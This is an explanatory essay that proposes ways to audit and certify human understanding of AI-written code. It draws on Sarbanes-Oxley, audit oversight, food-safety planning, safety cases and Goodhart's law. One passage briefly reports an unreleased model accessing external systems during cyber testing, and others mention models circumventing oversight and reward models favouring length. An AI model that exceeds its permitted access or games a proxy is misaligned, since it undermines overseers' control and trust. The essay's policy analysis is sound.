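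Executives can also refuse to sign. The law firm FaegreBD (2002) advised clients that the Act set no criminal penalty for refusing, but that the market would probably react badly. A refusal is informative partly because the SEC doesn't let anyone change the wording, even trivially. This rule stops lawyers from weakening the certificate with qualifications, but it also makes every company's certificate read the same, so investors can't use it to tell a careful company from a careless one.

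### Knowledge and controls

The second and third statements depend on what the executive knows. Suppose a sales manager records a sale that never happened, without the chief executive's knowledge. The accounts are false, but the chief executive can still truthfully state that they are accurate as far as he or she knows. On their own, these statements make ignorance an advantage, because an executive who knows less is less likely to sign a false statement.

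The fourth statement partly corrects this. The executives must have designed controls to ensure that material information "is made known to such officers by others". A chief executive who had told staff never to report bad news could not honestly sign that. The certificate therefore depends on a system for passing information upwards, which an outsider can test without requiring the executives to understand every sale.

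The SEC recommended that companies set up a committee to decide what is important enough to disclose, but it did not prescribe how executives should review a report. It estimated that certification would add five hours of work to each annual report from a foreign company, and described that work as "reading and thinking critically" about the report. Five hours is enough to read a long report closely, but not to check the transactions behind it.

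The executives also rely on standards that AI developers lack. Accounting rules define a sale and a debt, and lawyers have long argued over what counts as material. But the SEC did not want technical compliance to be enough. It interprets "fairly presents" to mean that companies must also choose suitable accounting policies and disclose anything else investors need for an accurate picture. An AI developer held to that standard could not report only the quiz questions that its engineers answered well.

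### Chains of signatures

Executives can't check everything, so many ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own units. This practice is called sub-certification. For example, the finance chief might collect a signed statement from the head of each division, who has already collected one from each department.

Collecting signatures from lower-level managers spreads understanding only if they examine the accounts before signing. A division head who reads the accounts and questions an odd figure may learn something that head office would have missed. If the division head signs just because all the department heads have signed, the signature makes one more person accountable but adds no understanding. The finance chief receives the same signed certification in both cases and can later cite it as a reason for having believed the accounts.

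A long chain of sign-offs can also be less reliable than it looks. If 40 division heads each have a 2% chance of signing an untrue statement, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one statement is untrue is 55%. Fraud raises the risk further because the people committing it will sign too.

The hypothetical AI developer could set up a similar chain of certifications. Engineers would sign for the changes they approved, team leads would sign for their engineers, and the head of research would sign for everyone. To test whether signing improves understanding, the examiner in a comprehension audit could ask the same questions about a change to the team leads who signed for it and to leads from other teams. If the signers did no better, the chain would have made more people liable for the change without improving their understanding of it.

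### The trial of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals, inflated its profits for years. Federal prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with taking part in the fraud and falsely certifying the company's reports. Former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified against him. His lawyers argued that these men had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

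Jurors don't give reasons, and an acquittal means only that the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. But the trial shows that a signed certificate does not establish what the signer knew. The accounts were false and Scrushy had certified them, so the dispute was about his knowledge. To prove it, the prosecution had to rely on people who had admitted to fraud themselves and could hope for lighter sentences if they cooperated.

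Certification may still be useful. One trial can't show how many executives have asked harder questions, or refused to go along with a fraud, because they had to sign. If an AI developer's certificate depends on what the signer knew, the company should keep a record, made at the time, of what the signer knew, including the briefings, the questions the signer asked and the answers. Such a record would help an honest research chief after an accident, but keeping it may lead people to leave bad news out of writing.

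### What auditors add

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls in each annual report. The U.S. Code also requires the outside auditors of larger companies to "attest to, and report on" that assessment. Congress exempted smaller companies from this audit requirement in 2010 and many newly listed companies in 2012.

An auditor is harder to mislead than a reader of the annual report, but the controls an auditor checks are mostly procedures. The auditor of a software company might confirm that two people approved every large payment. The auditor of an AI developer could likewise confirm that two engineers approved every high-risk change, without asking either engineer to explain one. The audit would cover understanding only if the company's control required approvers to be able to explain the change and the auditor tested whether they could.

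The SEC now wants to exempt many more companies from the auditor's attestation. In May 2026 it proposed requiring the attestation only for companies that have reported to it for at least five years and whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $2 billion. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would then be exempt, representing only 6.5% of the total value of such shares (Mondaq, *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*). In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make limited disclosure the permanent default for any company below the new limits. The proposal was not yet law in late November, when A&O Shearman expected the agency to finalize its main proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

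The five-year rule would matter most for AI. According to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking And Interpretation Updates*, it would apply to newly listed companies of any size. An AI developer could go public at a trillion-dollar valuation and not need an auditor to attest to its controls for five years. If it updated its coding agent every three weeks, it would go through more than 80 versions in that time. Exempting newly listed companies makes sense when the main concern is the cost of paperwork, but being newly listed doesn't make a poor understanding of training code any safer.

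### Who checks the auditors

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Act therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, partly by risk and partly at random, and examine the files to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. Because the selection favours risky audits, the share of inspected audits with deficiencies is not an estimate of the share among all the firm's audits. The comprehension audits described earlier have the same problem when they sample high-risk changes more heavily.

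PCAOB staff found that audit quality kept improving in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). PCAOB inspection reports on the six largest firms also showed better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*).

Enforcement fell over the same period. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors by the PCAOB and SEC in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The PCAOB brought 37 of them, about 31 before its chair resigned on 22 July and about six afterwards. Inspection and enforcement are separate, so the improvement in audits may be real. But a deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. An AI regulator could guard against this by having a second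 team re-inspect some of the same files without seeing the first team's findings.

The PCAOB has also asked for comments on changes to its inspections, including more attention to firms' own systems of quality control. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that one board member suggested considering whether the board should formally define "audit quality". The board has evidently inspected audits for two decades without an agreed definition of their quality, which suggests that it may be possible to measure understanding before defining it exactly.

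Audit committees, the groups of board members who oversee a company's auditor, use the results. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the chairs found trends in deficiencies and comparisons with other firms particularly useful for judging an auditor. Chairs can use both without knowing what an ideal deficiency rate would be.

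*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. The auditors would examine how companies use AI internally as well as the products they release, and could interview staff. Where necessary, they would choose their own measures instead of only confirming figures the company had selected.

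The proposal ranks audits on four levels by how much auditors must take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A comprehension score checked at level 1 could therefore still depend largely on what the company chose to show auditors.

### A certificate for a research chief

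The invented developer's research chief could not truthfully certify that people understand its AI-made changes, because its comprehension audit found approvers who could not explain the changes they had approved. The certificate below is an illustration modeled on the structure of section 302, using the audit results from the earlier example and some new invented figures.

> **Illustrative quarterly certificate of an invented AI developer**
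>
> 1. I have read the attached report on how people review AI-made changes. As far as I know, it is accurate and has no misleading omissions.
> 2. I do not claim that I or anyone else understands every change.
> 3. An examiner from outside the research division picked 60 changes at random within three risk groups and questioned the people who approved them. The approvers adequately explained 27 of 30 high-risk changes, 17 of 20 medium-risk changes and 7 of 10 low-risk changes. They found 44 of 60 planted defects. Missed interviews count as failures.
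> 4. I am responsible for making sure I hear about high-risk changes that nobody can explain. In a drill this quarter, 14 of 20 invented cases reached me within a week.
> 5. I have told the board and the outside auditor about every serious weakness I know of in these arrangements, and about any attempt to mislead the examiner.
> 6. We have updated our coding agent since the interviews, and the results do not cover the new version.

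This certificate would differ from company to company because it contains results, unlike the certificates that finance chiefs sign. It reports counts because the research chief can be certain of those, but not of the true rates for all changes.

Each statement would need evidence that an inspector could examine.

| Statement | Evidence beneath it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Notes of a meeting at which the examiner asked the research chief what had gone wrong in the nine failed interviews |
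| 3 | The full list of merged changes, the method of selection, recordings of the interviews, and both raters' scores from before they compared notes |
| 4 | The examiner's log of when each invented case began and when the research chief heard of it |
| 5 | Minutes of the board meeting and the auditor's own record of what the research chief disclosed |
| 6 | The dates of all updates to the coding agent |

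The drill tests the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate that did most to discourage executives from staying ignorant, the promise that important information reaches them. The examiner gives an engineer a realistic but harmless case, such as a change to a safety monitor that its approver cannot explain, and checks whether the research chief hears about it. With 14 of 20 cases reaching the research chief, the 95% interval for the true rate is 48% to 85%. The research chief could sign truthfully, but a board member should ask why the other six cases were not passed on.

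The last statement is necessary because the results can go out of date quickly. Sarbanes-Oxley lets executives rely on an evaluation up to 90 days old, and in that time the invented developer would update its coding agent about four times. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. The new agent might write clearer code, which would make the old results too pessimistic, but the research chief could not certify that without new interviews.

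### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

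They committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team confirm that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. This closely resembles Sarbanes-Oxley, which also combines internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and the president described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

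| | Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer states | Facts about a past period and about existing controls | What the company will do |
| How often | Every quarterly and annual report | Once |
| Who checks | At larger companies, an auditor whom the PCAOB can inspect | An auditor or evaluator, with no inspector above it |
| Penalty for a false statement | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison | None in the accord |

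The first row matters most because investigators can gather evidence that an executive lied when signing a statement about last quarter's accounts. A promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to prove false, especially because the accord does not define "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, although the companies will meet to agree on standards.

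The accord's controls should monitor models' "capabilities and alignment", particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not address whether anyone understands the models or the code behind them. As under the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, engineers' understanding would matter only if the company counted their review among its controls. Any company that says people check its AI-made changes arguably does count it.

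The signatories could close part of this gap without waiting for a law. When they meet to set standards, they could agree that any company relying on human review must show its auditor how often reviewers catch planted errors. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, it could turn the promises into regular statements of fact that executives would have to sign and could be punished for falsifying.

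## Regulating the process when understanding is hard to measure

The White House accord lets each company decide what its "robust internal controls" will be. A regulator could go further, without setting a pass mark for understanding, by requiring each company to identify where poor understanding might do harm, write a plan to control that risk, and keep records that show whether it follows the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this approach management-based regulation and contrast it with two more familiar kinds of rule.

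A technology-based rule requires companies to take specific steps, such as having two people review every high-risk change. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as catching 70% of planted errors, and lets companies choose the method. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires companies to analyse their own risks and choose their own controls.

Technology-based rules work best when companies are alike and change slowly, and performance-based rules work best when the regulator can measure results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, add that management-based rules are more likely to be cost-effective when conventional rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and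 when the size of the risk is uncertain.

In food safety, for example, inspectors cannot see or smell most bacteria, and perishable food may have to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. US regulators therefore require many food companies to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The company finds the points in its process where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit for each.

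| Step | Burger plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a hazard | Bacteria survive cooking | A reviewer approves a harmful error in training code |
| Find a critical control point | The grill | Approval of high-risk changes |
| Set a limit | A minimum temperature inside the burger | Reviewers catch at least 70% of planted errors |
| Monitor it | Measure burgers from every batch | Plant errors every week |
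| Correct failures | Hold the batch and repair the grill | Stop merging and re-examine recent changes |
| Check the plan itself | Test cooked burgers for bacteria | Look for defects that got past review |

### Where understanding fits and where it does not

Human understanding of AI-made changes seems to meet all four conditions. Developers have different codebases and tools, and both change every few weeks. Good tests of understanding take hours per person. A regulator would have to learn each codebase to write the questions. Nobody knows how much harm poorly understood code will do.

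But the burger plant can justify its temperature limit because scientists know what temperature kills the bacteria, while the AI developer has no such basis for its 70%.

Coglianese and Lazer also assume that companies know more about their own risks than the regulator does, as a food company does about its production line. An AI developer knows more about its code than any inspector. But if its engineers approve changes they don't understand, the company may not know where its weak points are, and it would have to test the engineers' understanding before it could write a good plan.

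The argument for leaving so much to companies is also weaker when there are few of them. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the US chemical safety rules covered more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for the regulator to study individually. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a regulator with enough expert staff could examine each one closely.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

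Coglianese and Lazer model a company's decision in two stages. It first decides whether to make a plan, which costs Cp, and then whether to carry it out, which brings a gain or loss of M. The company doesn't know M until it has made the plan, so it starts with an expected value, E(M). Without regulation:

- it makes a plan only if E(M) > Cp
- it carries out the plan only if M > 0

In one of their examples, planning has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the company, so E(M) is $100,000. If planning costs less than that, the company will do it voluntarily. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the company to spend $2 million on it:

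E(M) = (0.10 × $1 million) − (0.10 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The company is now better off not looking. A comprehension audit could have the same problem. If bad results oblige the developer to hire more reviewers or delay a training run, it has a reason not to run the audit. To counter this, the regulator must also penalise developers that skip the audit. If the audit costs $50,000, the expected penalty for skipping it would have to exceed $150,000. If the regulator caught only one offender in five, the fine would have to exceed $750,000.

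Sometimes requiring a company to plan is enough, because the company discovers that it would benefit from acting. Massachusetts relied on this in its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less but doesn't require them to carry out their plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

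They think companies more often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act, so regulators have to enforce both. Understanding is probably one of these cases. A developer benefits when its engineers can fix their own code, but much of the harm from a badly trained model could fall on other people.

### What happened to toxic chemicals

The best evidence on such laws comes from states that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in states with and without these rules. According to Stavins and Miller, the analysis covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, and 14 states had adopted the rules during the 1990s. Plants subject to the rules reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

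Massachusetts claimed that its law was at least partly responsible for an 87% fall in toxic emissions over the 1990s. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average. A before-and-after comparison of Massachusetts alone would have given the law too much credit.

The plants also reported the figures themselves, and had to report only quantities above a threshold. A plant that fell just below it would disappear from the data, as though it had stopped polluting. In *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds*, Bennear (2005) studied this problem in Massachusetts. According to Stavins and Miller's summary, up to 40% of the observed decline in releases there may have come from the reporting thresholds. Rankings that sorted plants into quarters by their reported releases may have been wrong 45% of the time.

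An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it asked for comprehension results only for changes above a certain size. If engineers then merged their work in smaller pieces, the number of large, unexplained changes would fall even though nobody understood the code any better.

### What happened in food plants

Food plants are a harder test of whether regulators can judge a plan. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) did in-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants, just under 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The figures don't give an industry-wide rate unless the USDA chose the plants at random, but they suggest that many companies had never properly analysed their risks.

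The USDA had inspectors at every plant who could check whether a company was following its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI developer's plan would be out of date long before a review that slow was finished.

The FDA visited fish processors only once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply.

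Yet food became safer. *Salmonella* contamination fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes. The USDA had also set performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so the planning rules may not explain all of the improvement. An imperfect plan may still be much better than none, but the regulator could tell that food was getting safer only because it tested the meat. An AI regulator that required plans but never tested reviewers would have no equivalent evidence.

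### Texas City and the wrong safety figure

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery was subject to the federal chemical safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer had used as an example in 2003.

They had reported general agreement that this rule and a similar one had improved safety practices, and cited a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the earlier of the two rules dates from 1992, so neither can explain the early part of that decline. A fall in total claims is also a poor measure of how well any one refinery controls the risk of a rare disaster.

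BP had a more specific figure, its rate of personal injuries, which had been improving. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that its refineries controlled the risk of fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries come from accidents such as falls and cuts, and the handrails and gloves that prevent many of them don't stop a tower from overflowing.

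A bug count could mislead an AI developer in the same way, because most bugs are small and easy to notice, such as a button that doesn't work. The total is weak evidence of whether reviewers would spot a subtle error in the training data.

### Leading and lagging indicators

In its process safety guidance, HSG254, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends pairing leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator comes from routine checks on whether a control is working. A lagging indicator records failures after they happen, ideally including small ones that hurt nobody. For alarms that warn when a tank is too full, the leading indicator might be the share that passed their monthly test, and the lagging indicator might be the number of times a tank was overfilled.

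The two figures are useful together because each can show when the other is misleading. If every alarm passes its test but tanks still overflow, the test is probably checking the wrong thing. If many alarms fail and no tank overflows, the company may have been lucky.

The invented developer could track four controls this way. The figures below cover its high-risk changes, of which it merges about 3,250 a quarter.

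| Control | Leading indicator | First quarter | Second quarter | Lagging indicator | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Changes reviewed by a named person | 96% | 100% | Defects found within 90 days of merging | 26 | 39 |
| Reviewers' judgement | Planted defects caught | 44 of 60 | 36 of 60 | Incidents caused by a change its approver could not explain | 2 | 3 |
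| Shared knowledge | Components that at least two people can explain | 31 of 40 | 30 of 40 | Incidents in which nobody on duty could explain the component | 3 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | Practice faults explained within a day | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Incidents, with median time to an explained cause | 12 (2 days) | 8 (6 days) |

Review coverage reached 100% and incidents fell by a third, but reviewers let more defects through and engineers took three times as long to explain what had gone wrong. A board that saw only the first two measures would be pleased. One plausible explanation for the worse results is that the company reached full coverage by reviewing each change more quickly.

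The evidence for that is still weak. If nothing had really changed, there would still be about a one in ten chance of a difference as large as the one between 26 and 39 defects, and about a one in eight chance of a drop as large as the one in planted defects caught. The company should investigate, because two warnings from different sources are harder to dismiss than one, but these figures alone would not justify stopping work.

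The extra defects could also have a harmless explanation. If the developer bought a better tool for finding old bugs, the count would rise even if reviewers were as careful as before. The developer could check this by running the new tool on the first quarter's changes too. Pollution figures are similarly ambiguous. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could increase or decrease the releases that companies report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

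The 90-day limit gives every change the same amount of time for its defects to appear. Without it, older changes would look worse because people had used them for longer. The limit also means that the second quarter's figure would not be final until the end of the third, but the planted defects give a much earlier warning.

### Time to an explained cause

The last indicator in the table comes closest to measuring understanding in real work, because engineers have to explain something that went wrong. But it needs a strict definition. Timing should start at the first sign of trouble and stop when an engineer can reproduce the failure, show that removing the suspected cause prevents it, and explain the connection to someone outside the team. Restarting the system would not end the timing, even if the problem went away.

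The company must also count incidents that nobody has explained. Suppose engineers explained five of the second quarter's eight incidents, after 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 days, and still had not explained the other three after a month. The median for all eight is 6 days. Leaving out the unexplained ones would reduce it to 4 days, and the company would look better because its engineers had failed to explain the hardest cases.

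An AI system might find the cause before any person does. This is good for safety, and the company should record the time of the AI's diagnosis separately. The clock would keep running until an engineer could explain the cause and answer questions about it. The difference between the two times would measure how far people's understanding lags behind the AI's.

A few incidents can't support a precise target, and incidents differ greatly in difficulty. Practice faults help because the company can give the same fault to different teams. They resemble the research chief's drill under the Sarbanes-Oxley model, but they test whether engineers can explain a problem rather than whether they report it.

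### The case for management-based AI regulation

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for regulators to rely mainly on fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails. They prefer a "leash", which allows movement but needs somebody to hold it. A company would document what its AI is for and how it could fail, and would follow and keep updating internal procedures to reduce the risks. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records.

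The EU AI Act already has a rule of this kind. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management that takes into account the knowledge and training the provider can expect of the deployer.

Coglianese and Crum would also regulate companies with a poor record more strictly, through closer monitoring, more disclosure or advance approval of their plans. For the invented developer, three unexplained incidents in a quarter might lead to more frequent comprehension audits. The rule would have to depend on more than the number of reported incidents, though, or it would reward companies for not reporting them.

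Human oversight is central to the proposal, and Coglianese and Crum expect staff training to be part of almost any plan. They compare it to the training pilots receive when their cockpit technology changes. But they propose no test of whether the training works or whether overseers understand the system. They warn that companies may "go through the motions" when they write plans, and they rely on audits to prevent this.

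An example from Coglianese and Crum suggests why auditing paperwork would not be enough. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. The human driver who was there to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. An auditor could have confirmed that every test car had a driver. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. The reviewers should also have asked how the company knew that its drivers were watching the road.

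### Safety cases and the Nimrod

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A plan can list the company's controls, but a safety case must also explain why they are sufficient, so a critic can look for the weakest step in the argument.

Suppose the invented developer argues that it can safely use model A to write training code for model B. Its case might rest on three claims:

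1. Automated monitors stop 90% of dangerous errors.
2. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors that the monitors miss.
3. The company would notice and reverse any error that got past both.

The first two claims imply that 3% of dangerous errors get through. But if the 70% comes from a test on ordinary planted errors, and reviewers catch only 40% of the subtler ones that monitors miss, the true figure would be 6%. The company would need to test its reviewers on errors that had already got past the monitors.

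The second and third claims in this argument depend on human understanding. Somebody also has to understand the argument itself. If an AI system wrote most of the safety case, an examiner should question the people who approved it, just as the examiner would question engineers who approve code.

A safety case can miss serious dangers when people treat it as a formality, as happened with the British military's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case should have identified the danger but had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they had little reason to search for evidence that it wasn't.

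An AI developer that has merged hundreds of thousands of AI-made changes without a disaster could easily fall into the same habit. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to state in each safety case what evidence would prove it wrong, and by having someone who gains nothing from approval look for that evidence.

AI developers already write plans to meet legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, the company's internal use of models, with respect to risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Circumventing oversight is a serious risk, but it differs from a failure of understanding, which can happen even when every change goes through review.

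An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In August, the company responded by tightening its restrictions on what models can reach and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such restrictions can work even if nobody fully understands the model. But a safety case for restarting a run after an incident like this would have to argue that the new restrictions address what went wrong, and nobody can argue that well until they can explain the cause.

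## How tests of understanding are gamed once they matter

If a developer can restart a training run only after its engineers explain an incident, the engineers have a reason to sound convincing whether or not they know the cause. Comprehension audits, planted errors and signed certificates have the same weakness. Regulators want to act on the results, which gives people more reason to distort them.

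### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the UK authorities' new approach to managing money, adopted in 1971, "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". He made the remark because, although the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 might have weakened many economic relationships, the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the ones the authorities had chosen as targets.

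People often shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The original is more precise and concerns the link between a measure and something else. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that this link can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Suppose a trial finds that reviewers who catch more planted errors also let fewer real defects through. If nobody's bonus depended on catching planted errors during the trial, the trial can't show that the link would hold if bonuses did depend on it.

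In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is more worrying. In the Soviet Union, the weight of a factory's output was a useful summary of its work until planners made it a goal. A nail factory then did best by making its largest nails. The reported weight could be accurate while the country ran short of small nails. Similarly, an AI developer could accurately report that its engineers score 95% on questions about how code works, even though they have stopped asking whether a change is a good idea.

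### Four ways a score and understanding come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind these effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect is a matter of luck. Suppose the invented developer's engineers average 70 points on a comprehension test, with a standard deviation of 10. The test's reliability is 0.6, which means that 60% of the variation in scores comes from real differences in understanding. The rest comes from chance, such as an easy change or a lenient rater. The company picks out the engineers who scored 90, two standard deviations above the mean:

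expected true score = mean + reliability × (score − mean) = 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82

On average, these engineers' understanding is only 12 points above the mean, which is 1.2 standard deviations of the test scores instead of two. They would score about 82 if they took a similar test again, even if nobody had cheated or forgotten anything. Engineers who scored 50 would likewise average 58 the next time, so a training course that taught them nothing would appear to raise their scores by eight points.

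*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, because anyone who knows the reliability can make the correction above. But the correction assumes errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines cases where very large errors are more common than that. If they are also more common than very large differences in the quality the score is supposed to track, then among people near the top, those with higher scores can have less of that quality. Leaked answers produce errors somewhat like this, because they raise a few scores a lot and leave most unchanged. If five of 100 engineers have the answers and score 100, and only two others score 100 honestly, five of the seven top scorers owe their position to the leak.

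The extremal effect occurs when people pursue scores so high that they fall outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their designers allowed for. In the invented developer's trials, reviewers caught between 40% and 80% of planted errors, and those who caught more understood the changes better. The company then appoints only reviewers who catch 98%. Scoring that high may take an exceptional eye for flipped conditions and shifted numbers, and a reviewer with that talent doesn't necessarily understand a change's purpose any better than one who catches 80%.

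Engineers who understand a change may give longer explanations because they have more to say. A company with good intentions might then train everyone to give longer explanations. Their understanding would stay the same, but their scores may rise if the graders have come to associate length with knowledge. AI graders could easily learn this association. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a model that scores answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better.

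In the adversarial case, somebody with different goals exploits the measure. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. If the developer paid reviewers for each defect they caught, two reviewers who were friends could leave easy defects in their own code for each other to find.

A regulator that looked only for cheating would therefore miss much of the problem, because the other three effects can all occur even in a company where everyone is honest.

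### Work that nobody measures

Honest engineers also have limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. It mainly studies the case in which the employee cares about the total effort but not how it is divided.

Suppose an engineer spends some hours a week studying the changes they approve, which an audit measures, and other hours helping colleagues and challenging doubtful plans, which nobody measures. The company pays a bonus for understanding:

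pay = salary + bonus rate × audit score

If the engineer moves an hour from helping colleagues to studying changes, the work takes no more effort, because the total hours are the same, but the expected bonus rises. The engineer therefore gains by moving every hour, however small the bonus rate. Without a bonus, the engineer has no reason to neglect either task and can divide the week as the company asks.

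Real engineers like their colleagues and take pride in their work, so few would go that far. But the model explains why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when one task can be measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding a task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. They had in mind a dispute over paying teachers by test scores, where critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the exam.

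One remedy in their model is to divide the jobs, so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. This would work badly here because a developer relies on the understanding of whoever approved a change, so it cannot hire specialists to pass its audits in that person's place.

Their other, more promising remedy is for an employer to encourage a task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If engineers win promotion by merging a lot of code, careful review slows their careers. Dropping that reward would free time for understanding the code without making any comprehension score a target. Limiting how many changes one person may approve in a day would have a similar effect.

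### The missile officers at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. They took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The pass mark was 90%, but commanders expected 100% and sometimes decided promotions on test scores alone.

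An officer who knew 97% of the material would pass a 30-question test about 99% of the time but get a perfect score only 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). The chance of three perfect scores in one month would be about 6%, so even very good officers could meet the unwritten standard only by luck or with help.

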